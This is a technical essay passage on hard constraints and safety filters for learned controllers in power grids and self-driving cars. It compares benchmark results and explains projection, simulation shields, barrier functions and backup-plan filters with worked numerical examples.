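Critics conclude that absolute constraints paralyse a machine. An optimiser with no permitted solution returns no answer, and a car that may never cross a solid line could wait behind a broken-down lorry all day. One reply is to write exceptions into the rule, though this only covers cases that somebody anticipated. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that forbids crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution.

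A more general reply is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule a score that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. If the rules form a single ranking, the car compares its options on the most important rule and uses the next one only to break ties. The method uses "no concept of infeasibility", so some option always comes out best. In the paper's example, the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses the line to avoid a collision.

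The scores matter most when every option is bad. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring harm by the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. If a person is standing where the obstacle was and the other lane is full, the braking car still can't stop in time, but it hits the person at 6.3 m/s instead of 20, with a tenth of the kinetic energy. A rule that recorded only whether a collision occurred would rate braking no better than not braking.

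Grid operators have also long ranked their constraints. When the frequency falls to 49 Hz, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers, violating the requirement to supply them, to save the grid for the rest. Grid survival ranks first, and keeping the cut as small as possible ranks second.

A ranked rule can still be hard if the ranking is strict, meaning that no gain on lower rules can justify a worse violation of a higher one. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough gain in comfort or speed can outweigh a slightly worse collision. Under a strict ranking, the controller breaks a lower rule only when a higher one requires it. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for instance, the car breaks its minimum-speed rule to obey a stop sign.

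However, somebody has to choose the ranking, and a wrong one can do harm. Waymo's recalled software let the rule "don't block the bus" override "stay stopped for the bus". *ScenicRules* (2026) argues that no single order suits every situation, since an ambulance on duty may drive against the traffic. Some rankings are ethically disputed. Censi and colleagues describe one that makes the car hit an object in its own lane rather than an oncoming vehicle, because it would be at fault for hitting the vehicle. Ranking by total harm might lead to a different choice if the object were a person.

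Strict ranking is also hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, so if even the smallest reduction in that risk outranks every other aim, the car should stay parked. To be usable, the top rule needs a threshold, such as "keep the risk of a collision on this trip below δ". The threshold avoids paralysis, but it brings back a probabilistic constraint.

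### From costly violations to hard constraints

With these definitions, the argument for hard constraints runs as follows:

1. Some violations cost more than any gain in performance that the controller could realistically achieve.
2. A controller trained with a penalty or a positive budget can still commit such a violation, if the violation is rare enough or the reward for it high enough.
3. An operator should not deploy a controller that makes this trade.
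4. So the constraints against these violations must be hard.

One objection to step 3 is that the harm from a violation can be very large without being infinite. If λ equalled the true harm and training found the best possible controller, then every trade-off the controller made would be justified in terms of expected loss, and adding a hard constraint could not reduce that loss but might increase it.

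The argument therefore needs a further premise, that designers don't know the costs and probabilities well enough to set λ. This is very plausible for rare disasters. In the earlier example of blackout costs, an analyst with 50 past cases could easily underestimate the average by a factor of 20. Setting a hard limit on a line's temperature takes less knowledge. Engineers need to know the temperature at which damage begins, which they can measure, but not what a blackout would cost or how often the controller would cause one.

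Step 4 is also too strong if "hard" means that a violation must be impossible. Nobody can promise that for a system that faces unbounded disturbances or events its designers never listed. A weaker version is achievable in principle. If the controller stays within its limits for every disturbance in W, and the designers choose W so that the chance of meeting anything outside it over a stated period is at most δ, then the chance of a violation in that period is also at most δ. The period must be finite because a constant risk at every step rules out any guarantee over unlimited time, as *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) notes.

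How small δ must be depends on the stakes. The hypothetical grid controller in the previous section broke even at a 1% annual chance of a blackout, or about one decision in ten million causing a blackout. If every violation caused a blackout, 99.9% safety at each step would allow blackouts 10,000 times as often as the break-even rate.

A larger W gives more protection but reduces performance. If a car with the brakes described above must be able to stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked vehicle 5 m ahead, it can drive no faster than about 19 km/h (12 mph) past a row of parked cars. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica was doing 27 km/h (17 mph). Many people would accept a 19 km/h limit outside a school at the end of the day, but hardly anyone would accept it on every street. Wachi and colleagues write that stricter constraints usually lower the reward, so the choice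 of constraint should depend on the level of safety the problem requires.

A budget is still a sensible way to limit minor violations, such as jerky braking or small voltage excursions, because their total harm is roughly proportional to their number.

### Safety during training and safety in use

A controller that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so it matters whether it makes them in a simulator or on the real system. Wachi and colleagues divide the methods into those that aim to meet the constraints only after training and those that try to meet them during training as well. Meeting them after training is enough for a controller that trains in a simulator and never changes afterwards, because an overload in a simulator damages nothing. It is also enough for a controller that learns only from recorded data, and Zhang and colleagues relax their hard limits for this kind of training.

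A controller that keeps learning while it runs a real grid or drives a real car needs to be safe during training, but researchers mean different things by this. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every controller the algorithm tries to keep its expected cost within a limit, so individual runs may still exceed it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the mean cost at each step, so that low costs at one step can't offset an excess at another. It allows violations while the controller explores, but requires their total to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If the total grew with the square root, for example, there would be 10 units of violation after 100 episodes and 100 units after 10,000. The average per episode would fall towards zero, but the total would rise without limit, which is acceptable only when violations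 do minor damage such as scratched paint, rather than causing blackouts.

The strictest methods give hard guarantees, which allow no violations during learning or deployment. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys these methods. It also explains that most research uses soft constraints because the agent can learn about safety from experience, without an explicit model of the system. But a controller can't learn from experience to avoid its first fatal mistake, so a guarantee that holds from the start of training requires prior knowledge.

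The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods suggests a compromise for a grid controller that trains in a simulator. It would use penalties during training, so that the controller can explore, and a hard check on each action once the controller is in use. The penalties then only have to produce a controller that performs well, because the check provides the guarantee.

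## Why learned controllers break constraints

Training a controller for average performance does not by itself rule out serious violations. Some violations raise the average reward, so better training produces more of them. Others lower the reward but remain after training because the controller rarely encountered the situation, encountered it only in an inaccurate simulator, or receives slightly different inputs in use. Most of the evidence comes from simulated power grids, where researchers can cause thousands of blackouts without harming anyone.

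### When violations pay

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) provides five simulated power-system tasks for testing reinforcement learning. In one of them, the controller decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run on a grid with 118 buses. Its reward is the negative of the operating cost. The simulator records overloaded lines and shortages of reserve capacity separately, so neither reduces the reward.

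They trained controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the controller in small steps. For comparison, they trained a constrained version, which adds an adjustable penalty for violations and sets the limit on violations to zero, and ran two hand-written rules. The "merit order" rule switches on the cheapest generators first until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve, but ignores line limits. The "all on" rule runs every generator. The table gives each controller's cost and the share of half-hours with an overload, averaged over five runs of 50 simulated days each.

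| Controller | Cost per day, normal conditions | Overloads, normal conditions | Overloads, line ratings cut to 85% | Overloads, demand raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58m | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Merit order | £2.89m | 12% | 34% | 17% |
| Constrained PPO | £3.50m | 6% | 16% | 9% |
| All on | £4.34m | 3% | 5% | 8% |

PPO produced the controller with by far the lowest costs, but it overloaded lines for about eight and a half hours a day. As training went on, its costs fell while overloads and reserve shortages became more frequent. The reward did not penalize overloads, so this was not a training failure.

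Constrained PPO eliminated the reserve shortages and cut overloads to nearly an hour and a half a day, but at more than twice PPO's cost. Pan and colleagues counted a controller as passing this task only if it caused no violations, and none of the four passed. Some lines were overloaded even with every generator running, so there may have been no choice of generators that would have prevented every overload.

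Sometimes increasing the reward also improves safety. In another of the tasks, the controller manages six flexible loads on a local grid with 33 buses, and its reward is the negative of the energy lost in the lines. Smaller flows reduce these losses and also keep the voltage from sagging. PPO without any constraint reduced voltage violations from about ten a day to about one every two months. However, it also cut customers' demand by about 17 MWh a day while saving less than 1 MWh a day of losses, so an operator would probably have wanted a constraint on the demand cuts too.

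### Dangerous situations are rare

Each situation influences a controller's training roughly in proportion to how often it occurs and how much reward depends on it. Suppose a dangerous combination of outages occurs once in a million steps. A training run of 20 million steps, the number Pan and colleagues used for the 118-bus grid, would contain about 20 examples, and the remaining steps would determine almost everything about the controller.

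Imitation has the same weakness. A million recorded scenes of human driving might include only ten that show a school bus with its stop arm out. A network that treated every such bus as a parked lorry could still match the human driver in 99.999% of the scenes. Its developers would find the error only if they looked at those ten scenes separately, and even then, ten would be too few to measure a small error rate.

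Constrained training also works less well when violations are rare. On the 33-bus grid, constrained PPO caused nearly one voltage violation a day, about 50 times as many as plain PPO. Pan and colleagues explain that once violations had become rare, the algorithm had little information for adjusting the penalty on them. It settled on a cautious controller that saved less energy than plain PPO, yet still broke the limits more often.

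A controller can gather more experience of dangerous situations by exploring, which means trying actions other than the one it currently rates best. Some algorithms explore by picking a random action in a small share of steps. If a car's controller acted ten times a second and 1% of its actions were random, it would take a random action every ten seconds on average. Developers therefore do most exploration in simulators. But a controller that never explores may not learn how to recover from a dangerous situation, such as a skid, because it has encountered only the states that its usual actions lead to.

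### Keeping a simulated grid running for a month

RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues built with European grid operators, measures how long an agent can keep a power grid from collapsing. It has 39 tasks on seven simulated grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 of the tasks the agent changes the grid's topology, and in the other seven it adjusts generation. Most of the grids have planned maintenance, and some have an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random without warning, as a storm might.

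The score is the survival rate, the share of a month that passes before the grid fails to meet demand or splits into separate parts. Marchesini and colleagues trained each method five times. The results below are averages for PPO on the easiest topology tasks, which have 50 switching actions, compared with more than 73,000 in the hardest.

| Grid | PPO alone | PPO, idle while all lines are below 95% load | PPO, restoring the original topology below 95% load |
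|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 buses, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A survival rate of 0.04 means the grid lasted a little over a day on average. On the 14-bus grid, a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity raised PPO's score from 0.74 to 0.99. The same rule raised the score of DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, from 0.07 to 0.86.

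Part of the benefit probably comes from making fewer decisions. Suppose each switching action has a one in 1,000 chance of starting a collapse. An agent that switches something at all 8,000 steps of the month would avoid a collapse in about one of 3,000 attempts, while an agent that acts only 100 times would avoid one in about nine of ten. Human operators also leave a healthy grid alone, but an agent that has to choose an action at every step must learn this from experience.

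Marchesini and colleagues also trained two constrained versions of PPO on the 14-bus grid. One was trained to allow no unmet demand or splitting of the grid, and the other to allow only a limited amount of line overloading and disconnection. Both struggled to keep the grid running and often exceeded their limits. They also overloaded lines more severely than the versions without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues hypothesize that the constraints made it harder for the agents to learn to perform well at all. This is plausible, since an agent that can't yet keep the grid running is unlikely to learn to do so within stricter limits.

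The result covers one constrained algorithm on the smallest grid, but constrained PPO reduced overloads on Pan and colleagues' 118-bus grid. Constrained training can therefore help or harm, depending on the task, though it did not eliminate overloads in either benchmark.

The survival rate is a lenient measure because a grid can last the whole month despite many overloads, and the unconstrained agents did break the overload limits. A score of 0.99 also doesn't show that the grid complied with the N-1 rule, because the opponent removes lines at random, whereas the rule requires checking every loss on the list. Marchesini and colleagues suggest exhaustive checks as an improvement for future benchmarks.

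Longer training reduces violations only if the reward discourages them. Pan and colleagues' PPO controller overloaded more lines as its training progressed. Marchesini and colleagues' agents might score higher with longer runs, since data collection stopped after 48 hours on ordinary processors. Faster simulators are already removing this limit. Pan and colleagues' software completed 20 million steps on the 118-bus grid in under nine minutes on a single graphics processor.

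### Conditions that differ from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller was trained in and the conditions it is used in. A car controller trained only on dry roads might learn to keep 45 metres from a stationary obstacle at 72 km/h. That distance is just enough for the car in the earlier braking example to stop on a dry road, but far too short on a wet one, so the controller would crash in the rain despite a perfect record in training.

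Pan and colleagues tested such shifts by cutting the line ratings to 85% or raising demand by 15%. With the lower ratings, constrained PPO overloaded lines in 16% of half-hours, up from 6%, while its daily cost stayed at £3.50 million. The unchanged cost suggests that it ran much the same generators as before, although the lines could carry less. Real line ratings also vary, and they fall on hot days with little wind to cool the metal.

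A controller may also record no violations because the test was easy. In a third task, 12 batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus local grid had to keep voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 times the nominal value. The plain PPO controllers recorded no violations, but doing nothing also produced none. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the band to between 0.96 and 1.04, the PPO controllers violated it in 10% of half-hours, compared with 12% for a hand-written rule, 17% for constrained PPO and 18% for doing nothing. Learning had helped, but the original test could not show how small the margins were.

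A simulator can also be wrong about the grid itself. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of a real German low-voltage grid to simulate a future with more solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. The controller receives readings from only 10% of the connection points. A classifier first checks whether these readings indicate a violation. If they do, a trained network sets how much generation or consumption to cut.

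Without any control, 726 of the test cases violated a limit. A controller trained on an accurate model of the grid reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% and left 60 cases unresolved. Hoppe and colleagues then trained another controller on a model whose line properties, such as resistance, had random errors with a standard deviation of 5%. When they tested this controller on the original grid, it reduced the total size of the violations by 79.6% and left 301 cases unresolved.

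The classifier accounts for part of the difference. It missed 119 violations with the inaccurate model, compared with four with the accurate one, and the controller does nothing when the classifier detects no violation. The network also cut too little power. Hoppe and colleagues infer that voltages tended to be higher in the inaccurate model than in the original grid, so low voltages looked less serious than they were.

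The errors were modest for old cables with incomplete records, yet they multiplied the unresolved cases by five. Most of the remaining violations were close to the limit, and using the controller was still much better than having no controller. The numbers come from one grid, and a different set of errors might have made the controller too cautious instead.

Noisy measurements had almost no effect on the controller, which still removed 98.8% of the violations with noise at the level the manufacturer specifies. Noise changes from one reading to the next, whereas a wrong line resistance can bias every decision in the same direction.

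### Small changes to the inputs

Input errors are most dangerous when an attacker chooses them, because they can all push the output in the same direction. For example, a simple controller might add 50 inputs, subtract another 50, and brake if the result is above zero. If the correct result is 0.5 and each input is wrong by 0.01 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and typically change the result by about 0.1, so the car still brakes. An attacker can use errors of the same size to lower the result by 1, to −0.5, and the car doesn't brake.

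A neural network often responds to small input changes roughly as a sum does, so random changes tend to cancel out, but deliberately chosen ones can add up to a large effect. A controller that tolerates random noise can therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate changes of the same size.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems: a robot that must reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, a car that must circle a track without hitting a wall, an electric motor, and a bicycle model of vehicle steering. They trained each controller to reach its goal and respect its safety constraint, using the robustness score of signal temporal logic as the reward. Before any attack, the robot and the car violated their constraints in under 2% of runs, and the other two did so in under 1%.

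The simulated attacker could change each quantity the controller observed by up to a fixed amount, but could not alter the system itself. Jiang and colleagues ran each test 500 times from random starting points. The table shows the share of runs in which the car violated its constraint.

| Largest change to any observed quantity | Attacker knows the controller and the physics | Attacker knows neither |
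|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 84% | 17% |
| 0.15 | 90% | 19% |

With full knowledge and changes of up to 0.10, the attacker also caused violations in the other systems, in 45% of runs for the robot, 34% for the motor and 45% for the bicycle model. The sizes of these changes apply to the simulators' own observations, so they do not translate directly into metres or volts on a real system.

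Controllers trained with an explicit violation budget still broke constraints under attack. Jiang and colleagues attacked controllers from four constrained training methods on the robot and car tasks. When the attacker had full knowledge and could make changes of up to 0.10, violation rates were 42% to 48% for the car and 52% to 67% for the robot. The car's rates were much lower than the 84% in the table, but still far too high for a real car.

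Older attacks of the same size, which aim to reduce the controller's reward, caused violations in only 8% to 9% of the car's runs. A developer who tested only against those attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger. The altered observations also made the robot and the car appear at least as close to their goals as they really were, so a monitor that tracked only their progress would have detected nothing unusual.

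These experiments assume an attacker who can alter the observations throughout a run, which is much harder on a real vehicle than in a simulator. Jiang and colleagues attacked only learned controllers, but false readings can also mislead a hand-written controller, as the attack on state estimation showed. The experiments therefore do not establish how much of the vulnerability comes from learning. They do show that a violation rate below 2% in ordinary tests does not guarantee safety against an intelligent attacker.

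### Whether newer methods are closing the gap

Newer agents do much better than the plain PPO baseline by planning, which means simulating the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapted AlphaZero, a method known for chess and Go, to switching on a 14-bus grid. The agent searches through sequences of switching actions and trains a neural network on the results. It survived 98.4% of the month on average, compared with 91.8% for the best PPO variant and 10.5% for doing nothing.

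It is unclear how much of this success is due to learning. A version that searched without guidance from a learned network survived about 90% of the month, about the same as a comparable version with that guidance. The largest improvement came from a simpler reward of one point for each step the grid stayed up. Zetto and colleagues conclude that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient" and recommend combining it with search and a few rules from power engineering.

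If collapses happened at random times, an average survival of 98.4% would mean that about one month in 32 ended in a blackout, or a chance of roughly 30% a year. The invented controller in the discussion of blackout costs broke even at a yearly chance of 1%. The comparison is unfair to the agent, because a real grid does not usually collapse within days if nobody switches anything. But it shows that a high benchmark score can still be far from the reliability a grid needs.

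The strongest recent evidence on larger grids comes from a controller that learned no decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes this controller, which competed on a 118-bus grid with unannounced outages. It uses optimisation and a library of switching actions to find promising candidates, then simulates each one ten minutes ahead. It kept the grid running in 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. This result can't be compared directly with RL2Grid's scores, because the scenarios were shorter and the controller could combine switching with changes in generation and storage.

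Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components. A network that suggested extra actions brought no detectable improvement, and a learned ranking of the candidates at best matched the hand-designed ranking. A network that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. They caution that these results apply to the models they tested and not to learning in general.

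The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, well within the five-minute steps. This weakens the argument that grids need learned controllers for speed, at least for switching decisions on a grid of this size. National grids are much larger, and frequency control must respond within a small fraction of a second.

Part of the controller's success also depends on how the competition simulates attacks. The simulated attacker never starts an attack in a region where one of its possible targets is already disconnected, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In tests on 764 local scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 706 scenarios with this trick and 679 without it, so most of its performance did not depend on the trick. On a real grid, keeping these lines disconnected would remove some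 spare capacity without protecting the region from storms.

The gap is therefore closing, but mostly through search, simulation and engineering rules that restrict what a learned component can do. Better planning makes violations less frequent, but 19 of the 208 weeks in the competition still ended in a collapse.

### Hand-written controllers and people also fail

Some critics object that every controller has the fault that the second premise attributes to learned controllers. The merit order rule overloaded lines in 12% of half-hours. On the 33-bus grid, a hand-written rule that responds in proportion to the voltage error caused about 200 times as many violations as PPO. People make mistakes too. Drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses, and a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

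This objection is correct within its scope. Training for average performance does not rule out serious violations, and neither do many rules that engineers write by hand. Rejecting PPO on the 33-bus grid because learned controllers break constraints would have led to far more voltage violations. The relevant comparison is between the controllers available for a task, including how severe their violations are.

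However, a hand-written rule's failures are often easier to predict. An engineer who reads the merit order rule can see that it ignores line limits, and can work out which lines it will overload on a given day. The PPO controller for the same grid is a neural network with about 200,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody can predict its failures by reading them. Engineers have to find those failures by testing, which is least effective for the rare situations that matter most. A complicated hand-written program can be nearly as hard to predict.

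Hand-written controllers can also make bad proposals. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran a conventional optimiser on its own in their 764 local scenarios. It completed 70, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. Most of its failures came from changes in generation that the power plants could not carry out. Yet the same optimiser was the most valuable component they tested inside the full controller, which simulated its proposals before using them. Removing it lowered the number of completed scenarios from 706 to 631.

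## Checking a controller's actions before they are carried out

The conventional optimiser that did badly on its own in the 118-bus competition became useful once another program simulated its proposals. Engineers can check a learned controller in the same way by putting a safety filter between it and the actuators. At every step, the filter either passes on the proposed action or replaces it with one that satisfies the hard constraints. Because the guarantee comes from the filter, the controller can be a neural network whose failures nobody can predict.

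A filter's task is easier than the controller's because it only checks one action in one state and doesn't have to find the best action. But it needs an estimate of the current state, a model of how the process responds, and an allowed action to substitute if it rejects the controller's. The substitute is often the hardest of these to supply, and filters differ mainly in how they find it.

### Projection onto the allowed actions

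Designers can build limits on individual actions into the controller. In *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025), each battery's controller outputs a number between −1 and 1, which software scales to the charger's range, so no output can exceed the charger's rating. Voltage limits are harder to build in because voltage depends on what all the batteries and buildings on the local grid do together.

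Projection deals with such limits by finding the allowed action closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to Vmin ≤ V(x, a′) ≤ Vmax at every bus

Here a is the proposed action, a′ is the action the equipment carries out, and V(x, a′) is the voltage a model predicts. The squared distance ‖a′ − a‖² is the sum of the squared changes. If the proposed action already meets the limits, a′ equals a.

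Suppose the model predicts a voltage of 1.06 at one bus, where the limit is 1.05. Each extra kilowatt of charging lowers that voltage by 0.0003 at battery A and by 0.0001 at battery B. The projection makes A charge 30 kW more and B 10 kW more, which lowers the voltage by 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01. Using A alone would take 33.3 kW, which is a larger change when measured by the sum of squares (1,111 against 1,000).

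Mylonas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 33-bus grid with five buildings. They fitted a linear voltage model to data because battery owners usually don't know the layout of the grid. Agents with the projection caused no voltage violations in a test week, while agents trained with two penalty methods caused one and three. The projection didn't reduce earnings, since the agents using it had a net benefit 12% below the best possible with hindsight, compared with 15% and 16% for the others.

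Mylonas and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their method avoids violations "by design". The voltage model's average error was 0.00138 of nominal, but an average is little guide to the worst case. If engineers knew that the error never exceeded 0.005, they could project onto a band of 0.955 to 1.045, and the real voltage would stay between 0.95 and 1.05. Without a bound on the error, a week without violations is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that none will occur, especially since one of the penalty methods had only a single violation.

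A projection can also protect against events that haven't happened yet. In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022), the batteries on a small grid must hold enough charge for it to survive losing its connection to the main network. With the full safety layer, the largest shortfall in charge was about 0.00000006, which is probably numerical rounding. A baseline agent had a shortfall of 0.67. When the researchers removed the part of the layer that covers disconnection, the agent trained with the layer had a shortfall of 0.40. It had not learned to meet the constraint by itself, so the layer has to stay in place after training.

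Exact projection can take too long. *HetGPS* (2026) describes a controller for thousands of electric-car chargers, where solving the problem exactly every hour would take too much computation. The software instead corrects one predicted violation at a time, starting with the worst, and stops after a fixed number of rounds, so some violations may remain. A later step sets the charging of any unavailable car to zero, which can undo part of the correction. A guarantee therefore has to cover the action that reaches the chargers, not just the output of the projection.

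In their review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with a neural network that replaces a conventional power-flow solver and runs more than 4,000 times faster. Its projection layer left voltage violations of up to 0.0104 of nominal. They describe this as "within the ±5% operational band", presumably because 0.0104 is small compared with 0.05. But a violation of that size above a limit of 1.05 would put the voltage at 1.0604 of nominal, outside the band. They conclude that hard feasibility requires a fallback to a conventional solver.

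Such a fallback can work well if the software detects when to use it. In *A Hybrid GNN-IZR Framework for Fast and Empirically Robust AC Power Flow* (2025), a neural network alone failed on 13.11% of test cases. The combined system identified every potential failure and sent it to a conventional solver, leaving no failures in that test set. If the software missed a doubtful case, it would still use the network's answer.

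### Simulating an action before taking it

Switching a power line is a yes-or-no decision, so a small correction may not be possible. Instead, a shield simulates the proposed action and blocks it if the simulated result breaks a limit.

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes software that previews each action in a power-flow simulator. If a voltage would leave its allowed band, the software tries the local capacitor bank both on and off and keeps the better setting. If that isn't enough, it changes a battery's reactive power by the voltage error divided by the voltage's sensitivity to reactive power. For example, if the voltage is 0.01 too low and the sensitivity is 0.0001 per kilovar, the change is 100 kilovars. The software adjusts the battery's real power last.

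A program that imitates an operator makes these corrections, although the paper calls them human guidance. The controller also learns to copy them. On a simulated 13-bus grid, voltage violations were less severe with this method than with the others, but this doesn't show that the trained controller would be safe without the simulator checking its actions.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) claims that a shield enforces safety whatever the quality of the learned controller. The study compares "flat" agents, in which one network picks each switching action, with two-level agents, in which a network sets a goal for the grid's topology and a lower layer carries it out. The shield simulates each action one step ahead. According to the paper's appendix, it blocks any action that would load a line above 98% of its limit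 and substitutes a do-nothing action.

Each episode lasted at most 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest load on any line, as a multiple of that line's limit, averaged over episodes.

| Test and agent | Steps survived | Peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, forced line outage: flat | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 buses, forced line outage: flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
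| 14 buses, forced line outage: two-level with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 118 buses: flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 118 buses: shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| 118 buses: two-level without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 118 buses: two-level with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield tripled the flat agent's survival after an outage, but lines still peaked at 1.14 times their limit on average. A one-step check can't prevent an overload when doing nothing would also overload a line, because the shield then has no safe action to substitute.

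The agents' small set of actions probably made the problem worse. The appendix lists only two kinds, doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. Disconnecting a line might leave every other line at 97% of its limit and pass the shield's check. If demand rose an hour later, the grid would lack that line's capacity, and the agents would have no action to reconnect it. The shield checks whether the next state is within the limits, but not whether it belongs to the recoverable set.

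The two-level agent did much better, but the shield may have contributed little, since it blocked only about five actions in 20 episodes. Malik doesn't report how the two-level agent performed during outages without the shield, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shield.

On the larger grid, the flat agent without a shield survived every episode and had almost the same peak loading as the full system. The study didn't report results for doing nothing on that grid, and perhaps that would have worked too. At RL2Grid's five-minute steps, 200 steps last less than 17 hours. The samples were also small, with 30 episodes under normal conditions, 20 after outages and apparently five in the comparison on the large grid. The text contains a leftover instruction to replace two figures with images from a draft. The study is decent evidence that a shield can delay a collapse, but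 its results contradict the claim that the shield guarantees safety.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the system is from the edge of a safe set. Its value h is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so the margin h may shrink, but by no more than a fraction α of itself per second. This implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which can get very small but never reaches zero. A system that starts inside the set therefore stays there.

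Consider a car travelling at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance d, with brakes that can slow it by b. It needs v²/(2b) to stop, so its margin is

h = d − v²/(2b)

If a is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a. The margin therefore changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v − (v/b)a

Putting this into the condition and solving for a gives

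a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With d = 50 m, v = 20 m/s and b = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so h is 16.7 m. If α is 0.5 per second, the limit is a ≤ 6 × (0.5 × 16.7/20 − 1) = −3.5 m/s². If the learned controller proposes to coast, the filter brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead. A proposal to brake at 5 m/s² passes unchanged.

The designers choose α. With α = 0.2, the filter would brake at 5 m/s² in the same situation, and with α = 1 at only 1 m/s². A small α makes the filter act early, while a large one lets the controller keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking later.

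The formula never requires the car to brake harder than it can. Since h is at least zero, the limit on a is never below −b, and it equals −b, or full braking, when h reaches zero. An allowed action therefore always exists, which was not true of Malik's shield.

A poor choice of h loses this property. If h were the distance alone, h = d, the condition would become v ≤ αd. With α = 0.5, a car travelling at 20 m/s would meet it at 40 m and break it a moment later, because braking cannot reduce the speed instantly. The margin has to include the stopping distance. Exponential barrier functions, which are more general, handle such cases by also limiting how quickly the rate of change of h may change.

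The guarantee assumes that the model is right, that the filter has the correct state and that the brakes respond at once. Real cars don't meet these assumptions exactly, so the margin has to be corrected. The half-second brake delay used earlier cuts it from 16.7 m to 6.7 m. If the computer checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks at this speed, and the designers have to allow for that distance too.

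With several quantities to control, the filter usually projects the controller's action onto the set of actions that satisfy the barrier condition. Two conditions can then conflict so that no action satisfies both, for example when an obstacle ahead requires hard braking but a lorry close behind makes it unsafe. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists this feasibility problem as open, along with deadlock, in which a robot stops safely in front of an obstacle and every correction keeps it there although it could have gone around. Finding a suitable barrier function h for a national grid is also a research problem.

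### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. It keeps a plan that is known to work and passes a new action only if it can find another such plan. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The filter looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal, keeps every limit along the way and ends in a state where a simple controller can hold the system safely.
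3. If it finds one, the system carries out the first action, and the filter stores the rest as the backup plan.
4. If it finds none, or runs out of time, the system carries out the next action of the stored plan.

If the model is right and a safe plan exists at the start, the filter always has a safe plan available, even if it goes years without using one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) adapts the idea to uncertain models by requiring that the plan work with a chosen probability. Its filter changes the learned controller's action only when it can't assure that probability.

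For the car, the plan can be to follow the proposal for one step and then brake fully until the car stops. A stationary car can't run into a fixed obstacle, so the plan can end there. The table compares the results when a controller keeps proposing to coast at 20 m/s. Checks happen every tenth of a second for the simulations and continuously for the barrier.

| Filter | Distance at which it first intervenes | Response | Result |
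|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the next step only | 2 m | full braking | hits the obstacle at 19 m/s |
| Barrier function, α = 0.5 | 73 m | gentle braking at first, then harder | stays short of the obstacle |
| Backup plan | about 35 m | full braking | stops less than 2 m from the obstacle |

The backup plan gives the controller more freedom than this barrier does, but its passengers have a rougher ride when it intervenes.

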